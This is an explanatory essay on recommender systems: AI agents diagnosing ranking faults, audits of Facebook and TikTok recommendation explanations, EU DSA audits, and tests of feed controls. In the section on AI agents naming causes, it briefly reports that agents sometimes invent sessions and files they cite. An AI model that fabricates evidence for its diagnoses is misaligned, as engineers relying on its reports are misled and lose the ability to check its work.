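In this incident, engineers at one of the world's largest technology companies watched a serious ranking fault for months without finding its cause. We can't tell from it how common such faults are, because companies rarely publicise them and this one became known through a leak. We also don't know whether the engineers used attribution tools, so the incident is not direct evidence against those tools. Meta may still have greatly reduced debugging time in the years before 2023, as it claims, because a company can fix most faults faster and still struggle with an unusual one.

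### When an AI agent names the cause

The AI agents that now help with this search can examine far more evidence than an engineer could. At Disney, *AURA* used a language model to judge 96,801 viewing sessions on one streaming platform, at a cost of $321. The model rated 18,901 sessions bad. Agents then looked for patterns in the bad sessions, such as horror promotions on children's profiles, and drafted changes to the recommender's code.

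A visible symptom can have several causes. *SR-Agent* (2026), which adjusts the rules that an online shop applies after ranking, gives the example of three similar shoes among the top six results. The shop may lack data about which products are alike, its product groups may be out of date, it may have set a threshold badly, or its limit on repetition may be too loose. Each cause needs a different repair, so an engineer who misdiagnoses the problem can change the wrong part of the system.

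*MOSS* (2026) has a language model assign each failure in search or recommendation to one of six categories and suggest a next step. One category is a limitation of the model that judged the result, which covers cases where the result was fine and the judgment was wrong. Staff can also ask an agent about the results, even if they have little technical background.

What an engineer knows after accepting an agent's repair depends on how she checked it. With *AURA*, she can read examples of the bad sessions, discuss the findings with the agents and reject their proposal. Because agents sometimes invent sessions and files, software also checks that the ones they cite exist, but this doesn't show that a file has anything to do with the fault.

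An engineer who reproduces the fault, changes only the suspected part and sees the fault disappear has good evidence of the cause, whoever suggested it. If she instead accepts the change because the explanation is convincing and the tests pass, she knows only that the change passed those tests. Airbnb's theory about cheap homes was also convincing, and the third design based on it matched the existing ranker in offline tests but then reduced bookings.

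Engineers may not have time to check every diagnosis so carefully. In the continuous version of *SR-Agent*, people review a random sample of about 1 percent of the diagnoses. If the agent made 1,000 diagnoses and 50 were wrong, reviewers would see about 10 diagnoses, including an average of 0.5 wrong ones. Over time, engineers can use such a sample to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but they can't use it to learn what caused the faults they did not review.

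Agents can still make rankers better. Meta reports that its agent for ads rankers doubled average model accuracy over a baseline across six models, while people oversaw the main strategic decisions. A company could therefore end up with better rankers but with engineers who know less about why each change worked.

Engineers who work with an agent might also benefit from first writing down what they think the cause is. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a ranker, as Kaur and colleagues did in census data, and counting how many wrong diagnoses engineers accept with and without this step.

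## Do the reasons shown to users match what placed the item there?

Outside researchers, like users, can't see what the ranker used, but they can control part of what goes into the system. They can buy an ad, so that they know whom the advertiser asked to reach, or run an account, so that they know everything it has done. An audit of this kind can show that a reason is false if it contradicts these records, but it can't confirm a reason that fits them, because the ranker may have relied on something else.

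### Buying ads to test the explanations

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested Facebook's explanations of ads. They recruited 35 people, mainly colleagues and relatives, who installed a browser extension that recorded each Facebook ad they saw and its explanation. The extension collected 26,173 ads over five months.

The researchers then ran 135 campaigns aimed at these volunteers. The ads suggested a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. For most campaigns, the researchers bid €25 per thousand views to make sure the ads appeared, although Facebook recommended €7 to €8. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer and produced 254 explanations, which the researchers could compare with the audience they had requested.

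Most explanations had two parts. The first gave a definite reason, for example that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second listed an age range, a gender and a location as other possible reasons.

The first part never contained more than one attribute. In 79 campaigns, the researchers required people to have two or three attributes at once. Every volunteer who saw these ads had all of them, but each explanation showed only one. The choice followed a pattern:

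| What the advertiser asked for | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|
| Two attributes of the same type | The one that more Facebook users had |
| A demographic attribute and any other type | The demographic attribute |
| An interest, with a behaviour or a customer list | The interest |
| A customer list and a behaviour | The customer list |
| People without a certain attribute | Nothing about the exclusion |

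The first row is based on 23 campaigns and 52 explanations, with no exceptions. Some other combinations had only one to four campaigns, so the order of types is less certain.

An advertiser could use this pattern to hide a sensitive choice. Suppose a lender targets a behaviour that suggests money trouble and that 2 million people share. The lender also requires that they use Facebook on a mobile device, which about 2 billion people did. The second condition hardly changes the audience, but the explanation would probably show it and leave out the first because it is more common. Andreou and colleagues point out that the rarer attribute would usually be more informative to the user. An attribute that 1 percent of users have explains far more about why this person is in the audience than one that 90 percent have.

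Some explanations also included attributes the advertiser had never chosen. The researchers specified no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in the volunteer's location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook presented the location only as a possibility. They do not think Facebook misled people on purpose.

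The explanations were vaguest for the most private data. Data brokers supplied 45 percent of the attributes offered to advertisers in the United States, including income and net worth. When an advertiser used one of these attributes, the explanation named the broker but not the attribute. Facebook also left these attributes off the page that showed users what it had inferred about them. A Facebook representative said the omission was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data.

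That page gave a reason for each inferred interest. About 97 percent of the 9,929 reasons in the audit were too general to act on, such as saying that the user had liked a page related to the interest without naming it. To check whether such reasons were true, the researchers created a new account and liked 22 pages. Facebook inferred 27 interests and correctly attributed all of them to liked pages.

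A sample of 35 acquaintances is too small to show how often explanations failed across Facebook, but one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation can be incomplete or misleading. The audit's scope is a more important limit. Andreou and colleagues divide the path to an ad into three steps: Facebook infers attributes, the advertiser selects an audience, and an auction matches ads with people. They examined explanations of the first two steps and left the third for later research. Ranking happens in the third step, so even a complete and correct account of the advertiser's choices would not have explained why a user saw one ad rather than another.

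### When a model picks the audience

This gap has grown since 2018, because Meta now encourages advertisers to let its models find the audience. With its Advantage+ tools, an advertiser no longer has to specify interests or demographics. The model chooses the audience using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people.

By targeting 60,000 women in Leeds, the shoe company excluded nearly everyone in Britain. If 6,000 of them see the ad, the ranker only narrowed the audience from 60,000 to 6,000, so an explanation of the company's choice covers a large part of the selection. If the company instead asks Meta to find buyers among 40 million British adults, the ranker does all the narrowing from there. The reason "The advertiser wants to reach adults in the United Kingdom" would then be true but would explain almost nothing about why a particular user saw the ad.

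Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, looked for signs of this change. Early in 2024 they paid 201 American Facebook users to submit ads from their feeds, with the explanation for each, in three rounds about a week apart. The users submitted 3,868 ads. To find cases where a general explanation was clearly inadequate, they picked out local ads, such as those that listed a nearby address or phone number.

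For 67 percent of the local ads, the explanation contained only generic information (the United States as the location, plus age, gender or language), which would not have told users how a nearby business had reached them. Another 17 percent listed an interest and 16 percent some online activity.

Castleman and Korolova call such explanations unfaithful. That is fair if the panel is meant to explain why the ad appeared, but it may still correctly report what the advertiser requested. The researchers also could not see which ads used Advantage+. Some local businesses may have set a broad audience by hand, so the 67 percent is circumstantial evidence about AI targeting.

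The study also tested a control that depends on the same older design. Facebook lets people choose "See less" for an ad topic and promises to show them fewer ads about it. Participants had either parenting or weight control as their topic, and the researchers told a random half of each group to choose "See less" for it. They scored how closely each ad related to the topic, counting loosely related ads as half.

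| Topic and group | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no change | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Exposure probably rose in some groups because the researchers had asked people who saw no related ads to visit relevant advertisers' websites. The researchers did this to imitate users who keep browsing a subject after asking to see less of it.

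For both topics, people who used the control ended up with fewer related ads than those who did not. But the change in exposure did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two groups, so Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control does not meaningfully reduce such ads. A more cautious reading is that the control doesn't remove a topic but might have a modest effect. Only 46 people used it for parenting and 28 for weight control, and each submitted at most 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

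Among people who asked for fewer parenting ads, the share of related ads rose from 15.5 to 18.3 percent for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7 to 4.1 percent for everyone else. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind for weight control ads.

The control's design suggests why it might fail. "See less" prevents advertisers from targeting a woman through an interest in parenting. If the advertiser never specifies that interest and a model selects her because she resembles earlier customers, there is nothing for the control to block and no specific interest for the explanation to include.

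Meta has changed its explanations since Andreou and colleagues tested them. In 2019 it added details about customer lists, which supplied part of what they had found missing, and by 2024 a single explanation could include both an interest and online activity. Meta also removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, after legal settlements over discrimination and public pressure about political ads. Advertisers now have fewer sensitive attributes to hide, but the model does more of the selection.

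In 2023, Meta introduced a summary of user activity, its most direct answer to the new problem. According to Castleman and Korolova, the summary comes from machine learning models similar to those that help deliver the ads. It was already in use during their study, but they sorted explanations by targeting information and did not test the summary separately. If the summary shows what the ranker used, it improves on a list of the advertiser's choices. An outsider can compare it with a user's browsing, but would need the ranker's inputs and predictions to know whether that browsing affected the ad's placement.

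### Reasons for videos on TikTok

Researchers studying recommended videos usually have no advertiser whose instructions they could control, so they have to control the viewer. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Some only watched, while others liked or shared videos or followed creators. The researchers collected the videos TikTok recommended and the reasons it gave, then compared the reasons with the videos' descriptions and each account's activity.

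Certain general reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", were always present. Many of the other reasons conflicted with the account's behaviour. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

This is unusually clear evidence of an unfaithful reason, because comments that don't exist can't have caused a recommendation. The 34 percent figure covers only one reason on one account, so it can't be applied to all of TikTok's reasons, and other reasons given for the same videos may have been correct. The test would also miss many errors on a real person's account. If Ana had once commented on a baking video, "You commented on similar videos" would look right to her and to an auditor, even if her comment had no effect on the ranking.

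The audit doesn't establish how the false reasons arose. TikTok may select reasons from a fixed list using a rule that has little connection to the ranker, which would fit both their general wording and the mistakes. In an announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, TikTok said the tool was meant to help people understand why it had recommended a particular video, but a reason that appears in every explanation can't do this, even when it is true.

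TikTok may have corrected the reasons it shows users since the audit. Researchers have rerun other TikTok audits, but the main replication, published in 2025, reused only this audit's methods of measuring similarity and did not retest the reasons.

Many recommendations on other platforms come with no reason. According to *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025), X explained ads but not posts or suggested accounts. Instagram explained ads, posts and its Explore page but not Reels, although Meta had said two years earlier that it would extend explanations to Reels.

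### How much of the feed is personal

The explanation "Popular in your country" may be close to the truth for videos that TikTok did not choose based on the viewer's interests. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common such videos are, using viewing histories that 347 people obtained from TikTok under European data protection law and donated to researchers. Of these histories, 220 contained at least 1,000 videos.

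The researchers counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the person had liked among the previous 50. Slightly more than half of the videos qualified. Some would qualify by chance, because unrelated videos often share hashtags. When the team shuffled videos between users, about 20 percent still qualified. After allowing for these chance matches, they concluded that TikTok draws on known interests for 30 to 50 percent of a person's first thousand videos.

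By this estimate, at least half of the early feed has no visible connection to what the viewer has done. TikTok may be testing new subjects on her. If so, a faithful reason would be "We want to find out whether you like this". The audit's examples include no such reason.

The estimate depends on hashtags and creators, so it can miss other forms of personalisation. If a ranker showed Ana a nine-second clip because she finishes short clips, the method would probably count the clip as unrelated to her interests. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that platforms could use their method to write more precise explanations, for example that someone had liked 20 sports videos among the last 50. That message would be easy to check against the user's history, but it would justify the recommendation rather than describe how it was made unless the ranker had used those likes.

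Researchers also disagree about which actions shape the feed. In the donated data, the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14 percent of their videos, compared with 3 percent for the least personalised quarter. Videos from accounts they followed made up 30 percent of their feeds, compared with 2 percent for the least personalised quarter. Some of this difference comes from the method, because likes and follows were among the conditions for counting a video as personalised.

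In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier experiments and got a different result (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They ran automated accounts in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the account liked certain videos. In most cases, each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions. Watching a video for longer had the strongest effect, and following its creator had the second strongest. Liking videos at random did not make the feed more personalized, but liking videos on consistent themes eventually did.

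Even two accounts that behaved identically saw very different feeds. The average similarity of their hashtags was 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in the study the team was repeating, which was more than three years older. A fixed list of reasons could therefore become less accurate as the ranker changes, even if it was right when TikTok wrote it.

The choice of measure also affected the findings. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries by the proportion of hashtags they shared, location seemed to have a very large effect on the feed. When they counted two videos as similar if they had one hashtag in common, feeds from different countries were about 65 percent similar, compared with 80 to 90 percent for feeds from the same country.

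The team found a more serious problem when it requested its accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. An audit run on the website may therefore be measuring the effect of likes that TikTok never counted. The reason about comments is still wrong, though, because the accounts that were shown it had never commented.

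Newer methods avoid some of these difficulties. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) audits the mobile app with cloned accounts, which share the same history, and tests a different way of controlling the feed on each. *ClipMind* uses AI models rather than hashtags to judge what videos are about. It found that TikTok recommended more and more similar videos to accounts interested in food or beauty, but found no spiral into extreme content for accounts interested in war or mental health. How much TikTok personalises its feed therefore seems to vary by subject, which makes it even harder for one general reason to fit every video.

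### Auditors with inside access

The annual audits under the EU's Digital Services Act could in principle establish whether the reasons shown to users match what placed the item, which outside researchers can't do. Platforms must give the auditors all relevant data, including data about their algorithms. Holznagel read most of the first audit reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024, and found little testing of recommender systems (*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025).

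The accounting firm EY compared YouTube's code and internal documentation with its public list of the main ranking parameters and reported that they matched. This is evidence that a general description, such as one on a system card, can be accurate, but it doesn't show that the reason given for any one video is correct. EY also declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements.

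Meta (2024) presented EY's audit of the company as a success, reporting that more than 90 percent of the conclusions showed full compliance and that none were "adverse". But EY had agreed with Meta not to offer legal interpretations and let the company define ambiguous terms. EY also reached no conclusion on several duties that the European Commission was investigating. As Holznagel argues, such an auditor ends up checking whether a company complies with the company's own reading of the law.

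*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and traces the weakness to methods borrowed from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers and confirm that a procedure exists at the time of the audit. This works for financial records, but a ranker can behave differently a week later even if no one has changed a procedure. The paper also warns of circular checks, in which auditors rely on information from the system they are testing. An auditor who used TikTok's stated reasons as evidence of how its feed works would have concluded that an account's comments shaped its recommendations, even though the account had made no comments. The paper recommends adding tests with simulated users.

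Companies published a second round of reports in late 2025, according to Compact (2026).

### What outsiders can't check without ranking logs

Simulated users have limits too. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the ads TikTok shows to minors, covered four topics in one location and collected its main data over ten days. Each account had a single interest and almost no history, unlike a real teenager's. Platforms also try to remove automated accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their study and 15 more afterwards.

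Public data can show some of the ranker's overall effects. For ads about politics and social issues, Meta publishes both the audience the advertiser requested and the audience the ad reached (*Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, 2025). If an advertiser asks for all adults and 80 percent of the people who see the ad are men, something after that choice produced the imbalance. It could be the ranker, the auction or a difference in who was online, and the totals don't explain why any one man saw the ad.

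Researchers' access even to public data is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a provisional finding that neither company gives researchers adequate access. Researchers quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts Echo EU Concerns Over TikTok's Ad Transparency Gaps* say TikTok's ad archive can block a user after a few queries. TikTok has since made binding commitments on ad transparency, with deadlines of two to twelve months, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

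To test a reason such as "because you watched similar videos", an auditor would need more than a complete archive of ads and videos. She would need the ranking log for the request that produced the recommendation, with the user's features, the competing candidates, the predicted probabilities and the rules applied afterwards. She would also need the version of the model that was running at the time, which on some platforms changes within minutes. She could then run an ablation test, removing all the similar videos from the user's history at once and checking whether the recommended video kept its place.

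Companies can keep such records, as LinkedIn did for its engineers' debugging console. The logs contain private user information, so a platform could not simply publish them, but it could let an auditor run the test on the platform's machines and report only how many reasons failed. In 2025, the EU adopted detailed rules on giving approved researchers access to platforms' data. It is not yet clear whether those researchers will be able to obtain ranking logs or only more data about what appeared on the screen.

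## Do users understand and steer their feeds better?

An accurate explanation may do little for the person who reads it. Suppose Ana taps "Why am I seeing this?" and learns that the app showed her a clip because she finishes short videos. She may feel better informed, get better at guessing what will appear tomorrow, or manage to see fewer such clips. Any of these can happen without the others, but studies often group them under a term such as "transparency". Only predicting and steering the feed are among the four abilities, and a questionnaire about how clear an explanation seemed measures neither.

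### When people want a reason

Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. They mostly wanted an explanation when something unfamiliar appeared or when they worried about their data. Several could not understand how Facebook seemed to know what they had searched for elsewhere or discussed with a friend. They wanted explanations to be short and free of technical language, and some wanted them only on request. One suggested a message saying that Facebook had recommended a group because it was similar to one the user had joined and the two groups shared eight members.

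Many also wanted to correct the recommendations, which supports the platforms' argument for putting a control beside each reason. But a message such as "Because you follow this page" would not have answered their questions about where Facebook got its data.

Facebook had offered explanations for posts since 2019, yet most of the interviewees had no experience of them and had to imagine how they would react. The interviewees were volunteers aged 18 to 40, most of them students, so we can't infer from them how common this is among Facebook's users. There appear to be no public figures for how many people open these explanations on any major platform. If few people do, improving the wording could have only a small effect on most people's understanding. A low rate would not necessarily mean that the explanations had failed, because people who want a reason only when something surprises them will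 seldom look for one.

### Feeling informed

People who read the explanations seem fairly content with them. *Understanding the "Why"* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) showed 120 participants scenarios with explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants rated how understandable and clear the explanations were, whether they could act on them, and how much trust, satisfaction and scepticism they felt. Those who already knew more about algorithms gave better ratings, and this prior knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation.

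Alam and colleagues conclude that better design is not enough and that users also need enough knowledge to interpret what they read. That may be right, but they compared people who already differed in what they knew, so teaching someone about algorithms might not have the same effect.

The study also found that participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People can find an explanation clear and still suspect that it leaves something out. The audits of Facebook's ads and TikTok's videos suggest that this suspicion is correct.

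An explanation can produce trust even when it contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) builds on a psychology experiment at a library copying machine. When a stranger asked to go first with five pages, 60 percent of people agreed. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which gives no actual reason, 93 percent agreed. When the stranger gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94 percent agreed.

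Eiband and colleagues built a mock-up of a meal recommendation app to see whether software could have the same effect. Thirty participants used it to plan a diet for a mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app used age, weight and height to work out nutritional needs, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

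| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the app after reading an explanation with no real content, compared with six who read a real one. With ten people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but the gap between either group and the people who saw no explanation is harder to attribute to chance.

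The salad is weaker evidence because its empty explanation also included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that claim rather than to an empty "because". All 30 participants had a background in information technology, so their trust probably didn't come from ignorance of computers.

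Empty or false explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI system's prediction. Some also saw a bogus explanation, which sounded convincing but did not reflect how the system had reached its answer. Fewer people followed the AI with a bogus explanation than without one, and participants tended to trust their own intuition.

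People can judge a song for themselves by listening to it, but few know how an app calculates a diet. Feeds fall somewhere in between, because users can check a stated reason against what they remember doing but not against what the ranker did. If a company tests a new explanation only by asking whether users feel informed, it should therefore also test a version that contains no information, as Eiband and colleagues recommend. Otherwise it can't tell whether users are responding to the information or just to being given a reason.

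### Confidence before and after a test

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) compared how well people thought they understood a model with how well they could predict its output. The model estimated the risk that a borrower would default on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with shading based on SHAP values to show how each detail raised or lowered the estimated risk. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

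Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. Online, the average rose from 4.33, when they had seen only the model's predictions, to 4.75, after they had explored the explanations. They then wrote how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions. In six, they had to choose the right range for a borrower's risk from five options, and in the other two, they had to pick which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk.

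The online group got 2.66 questions right on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. After seeing their results, 72 percent of the online group and 63 percent of the supervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's average rating fell to 3.64, below what it had been before they saw any explanation.

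Taking the test did not noticeably lower people's confidence. Online, average confidence stayed at about 4.6 until people saw which answers were wrong. A feed never shows users which of their predictions were wrong. If Ana expects more posts about bread and gets them, she remembers being right, and she has little reason to keep count of the times she was wrong.

The experiment had no group that took the test without explanations, so it can't show whether the SHAP values improved people's predictions. But participants overestimated what they had learned, even though the model had only seven features, far fewer than a production ranker.

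General descriptions of a system, like those on a system card, seem to help with some judgements more than others. *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment that compared several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed algorithm. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the feed works and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations helped less with judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

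This pattern is plausible. Someone who learns that a feed favours posts with many comments can see that it is biased, and perhaps object, but she still can't tell whether a particular post deserved third place because she doesn't know how the other posts scored. However, Rader and colleagues measured people's beliefs and judgements, not whether they could predict the next post. Facebook's feed has also changed since 2018 and now includes many more recommended posts from accounts that users don't follow.

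### Which rankers people can predict

A much larger experiment did test whether people can predict how a feed ranks posts. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,250 Americans to one of 25 ranking algorithms. Each participant saw political posts from X in the order their algorithm ranked them, without any description of the rule. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

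Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to be *available*, meaning it used an idea people would readily think of, such as likes or rudeness. It had to be *compact*, so that people could hold the rule in mind as a single idea. And it had to be *aligned*, meaning it applied the idea the same way the person did.

People chose the right post 85 percent of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time for the others. Guessing would give 50 percent. The lowest result in the first group was 79.6 percent, and the highest in the second was 61.6 percent.

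The complexity of the software did not decide the outcome. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, even though a large language model had scored the posts. They did poorly with a rule that simply counted words such as "I" and "my", because hardly anyone thought of it. Another rule used only numbers that every participant could see:

score = (likes − 20 × retweets) / views

A post with 500 likes, 10 retweets and 10,000 views would score 0.03, and one with 300 likes, 2 retweets and 4,000 views would score 0.065. The second post would rank higher although it has fewer of all three. The formula fits on one line, but few people could work it out from examples.

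These results complicate the case for readable rankers, since people may find a simple formula harder to predict than an unreadable model. Participants who had worked out the exact rule predicted 97.5 percent of the pairs correctly, so the difficulty lay mostly in finding the rule, and an explanation could help with that. Many participants would probably have done well if told that the feed counted "I" and "my". But a one-sentence explanation can't reduce a long formula with many weights to a single idea.

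People who failed to find the rule often named several factors, such as views, retweets, the date and whether a post mentioned Trump, without saying how they fitted together. Facebook's list of general influences on the feed has the same weakness, because readers can make almost any result fit it afterwards but can't use it to predict the next one.

Correct predictions don't prove that someone has understood the rule. One participant put the shorter post first every time and scored 87 percent, although the algorithm she was predicting ranked posts by a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Length happened to correlate with the formula's score in these posts. If the mix of posts changed, her method could stop working without warning.

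The 85 percent figure is probably too high for a real feed. The experiment compared posts from near the top of the ranking with posts from near the bottom, but a user may want to know which of two similar posts will come first. None of the algorithms was personalised, and few came from actual platforms. Popowski and colleagues expect many platforms' rankers to be hard to predict because they combine too many ideas. They think personalised recommendations may still be available and aligned, since people readily think of the idea "it picks what I like", but they did not test this.

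### What "Not Interested" does on TikTok

Steering is easier to test than understanding, because researchers can count what appears on the screen. *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, by Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University, measured how much TikTok's feed changes when an account rejects a topic. The team ran automated accounts in the mobile app and trained each on cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account first watched 25 videos on its topic from the search page, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

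By the end of this stage, 44.5 percent of the videos shown to accounts trained on cooking were about cooking. The share was the same for sports betting and 38 percent for fitness. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 percent of the videos and each of the other topics made up 1.5 percent.

The researchers then cloned the trained accounts by sending TikTok the same viewing history from new accounts. This let them test different responses from the same starting point. Some clones skipped every video within two seconds. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".

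In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them and 16 percent for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that used "Not Interested", they made up 4.75 percent, which was not significantly different from a feed with no personalisation. These accounts saw only about ten cooking videos each, so about ten presses were enough to reach that level.

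Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

TikTok's most effective control, "Not Interested", is hard to find. A user has to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach it. Someone who wants fewer videos like that one has little reason to look under "Share" and is more likely to swipe to the next video, which sends a weaker signal.

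Users have complained that the button doesn't work, and the experiment doesn't prove them wrong. Cooking videos fell from about 61 in 200 to about 10, but a person who wants no cooking videos would still see one in every 20. Real users are also less consistent than a program that rejects every video on one topic. On the other hand, they may watch something else they enjoy, which the test accounts never did, and this gives TikTok a new interest to follow.

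In the last stage, some accounts stopped objecting and started watching the topic again, while matching accounts continued to object. The researchers counted a relapse when the first kind of account saw significantly more of the topic than the second:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

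Earlier use of the button therefore seems to have given some lasting protection, but not reliably. Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who was tired of cooking videos in spring may enjoy them again in autumn and would want the feed to adjust. But a user who is trying to stop gambling may watch a few betting clips in a weak moment and would still want her earlier request to hold, as Trattner argues it should.

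The accounts in this stage watched every video on the topic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a single lapse. It also doesn't show whether a topic comes back when a user stops pressing the button but keeps ignoring the videos.

### Control without understanding

The TikTok accounts were scripts that contained no information about how the ranker worked, and the button still worked. A user likewise needs to know only which videos she doesn't want, because the system can adjust her feed accordingly.

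Suppose a feed scores each video by the predicted chance that a user finishes it, minus twice the predicted chance that she marks it "Not Interested". For a cooking clip these chances are 30 percent and 1 percent, so the clip scores 0.28. After she marks ten similar clips "Not Interested", the ranker raises the predicted chance that she will reject this one to 12 percent, and its score falls to 0.06. She can lower the score this way without knowing the weight, the two predictions or how the ranker measures similarity.

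Users need to check whether a control worked, because it can feel effective even when it does nothing. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) describes earlier research in which people felt more satisfied with their news feeds after receiving placebo controls. Counting items is therefore a better test of a control than asking users whether they feel in charge. Castleman and Korolova counted ads and found that Facebook's "See less" control for ad topics made no significant difference.

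Conversely, a user may know the true reason for a recommendation but be unable to use it, as with "Popular in your region". In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their recommendations, one participant noticed that finishing a single long video had filled her feed with related posts. She then had to mark such posts "Not interested" several times to weaken the effect. If she was right about the cause, knowing it didn't spare her that work, because she couldn't undo having watched the video.

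Other participants in that study steered their feeds by changing their behaviour. They lingered on posts they wanted more of, followed accounts whose names they didn't care to remember, or stopped using an app for a while to let the recommendations "cool down". Some talked loudly about a subject so the app would overhear them. Lingering probably works, since many rankers use watch time. Talking to the phone may do nothing, but someone who believes it works will sometimes see the subject appear afterwards and take this as proof.

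An explanation helps users steer their feeds most when it identifies one thing they can remove, such as the purchase that led to fishing rod recommendations. Most items in a feed depend on hundreds of small actions, so for those items, a button on each one may be more useful than an explanation.

### Whether people find and use the controls

Even a control that works in an experiment doesn't help people who don't know what it does. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44 percent of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations. This figure measures awareness rather than use, and it covers only one button on one platform.

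People also choose the controls that take the least effort. *PILOT* (2025) tested three sets of feed controls with ten participants. In one set, nine used the buttons on individual posts, while only four wrote a request in ordinary language. The other six had already got what they wanted from the other controls. Some participants did not want complete control. One liked the idea of about 10 percent of the feed being chosen without regard to their wishes, and another wanted some unselected posts mixed in to find something new.

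Instagram seems to recognise that "Your Algorithm", its editable list of interests, has a visibility problem. Net Influencer reports that the company is testing ways to bring the list into everyday use, such as letting users pull down on the main feed to open it or tap buttons under a Reel to ask for more or less of the same. Mosseri wrote that he wanted to turn it "from a setting to something that feels central" to the app.

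No independent test of the 2026 "Your Algorithm" controls appears to be public. The closest study is *Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026), a randomised trial registered in July, with the intervention running from July 24 to September 30. Researchers show one group how Instagram's built-in tools can shape the feed and encourage them to use the tools. The other group answers the same survey without this information. No results appear to be public yet.

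The design can separate the effect of offering help from the effect of using the tools. Suppose 40 percent of the encouraged group use the tools, compared with 10 percent of the others, and unwanted posts fall by 3 percentage points across the whole encouraged group. The encouragement led an additional 30 percent of people to use the tools, so if it affected feeds only through the tools, the reduction for those people would be 3 / 0.3 = 10 points. The 3-point figure is more useful to a platform measuring how much its controls help the average user, and the 10-point figure to a user deciding whether to try them. Because the encouragement covers Instagram's built-in tools in general, the trial may not show how much of any change comes from "Your Algorithm".
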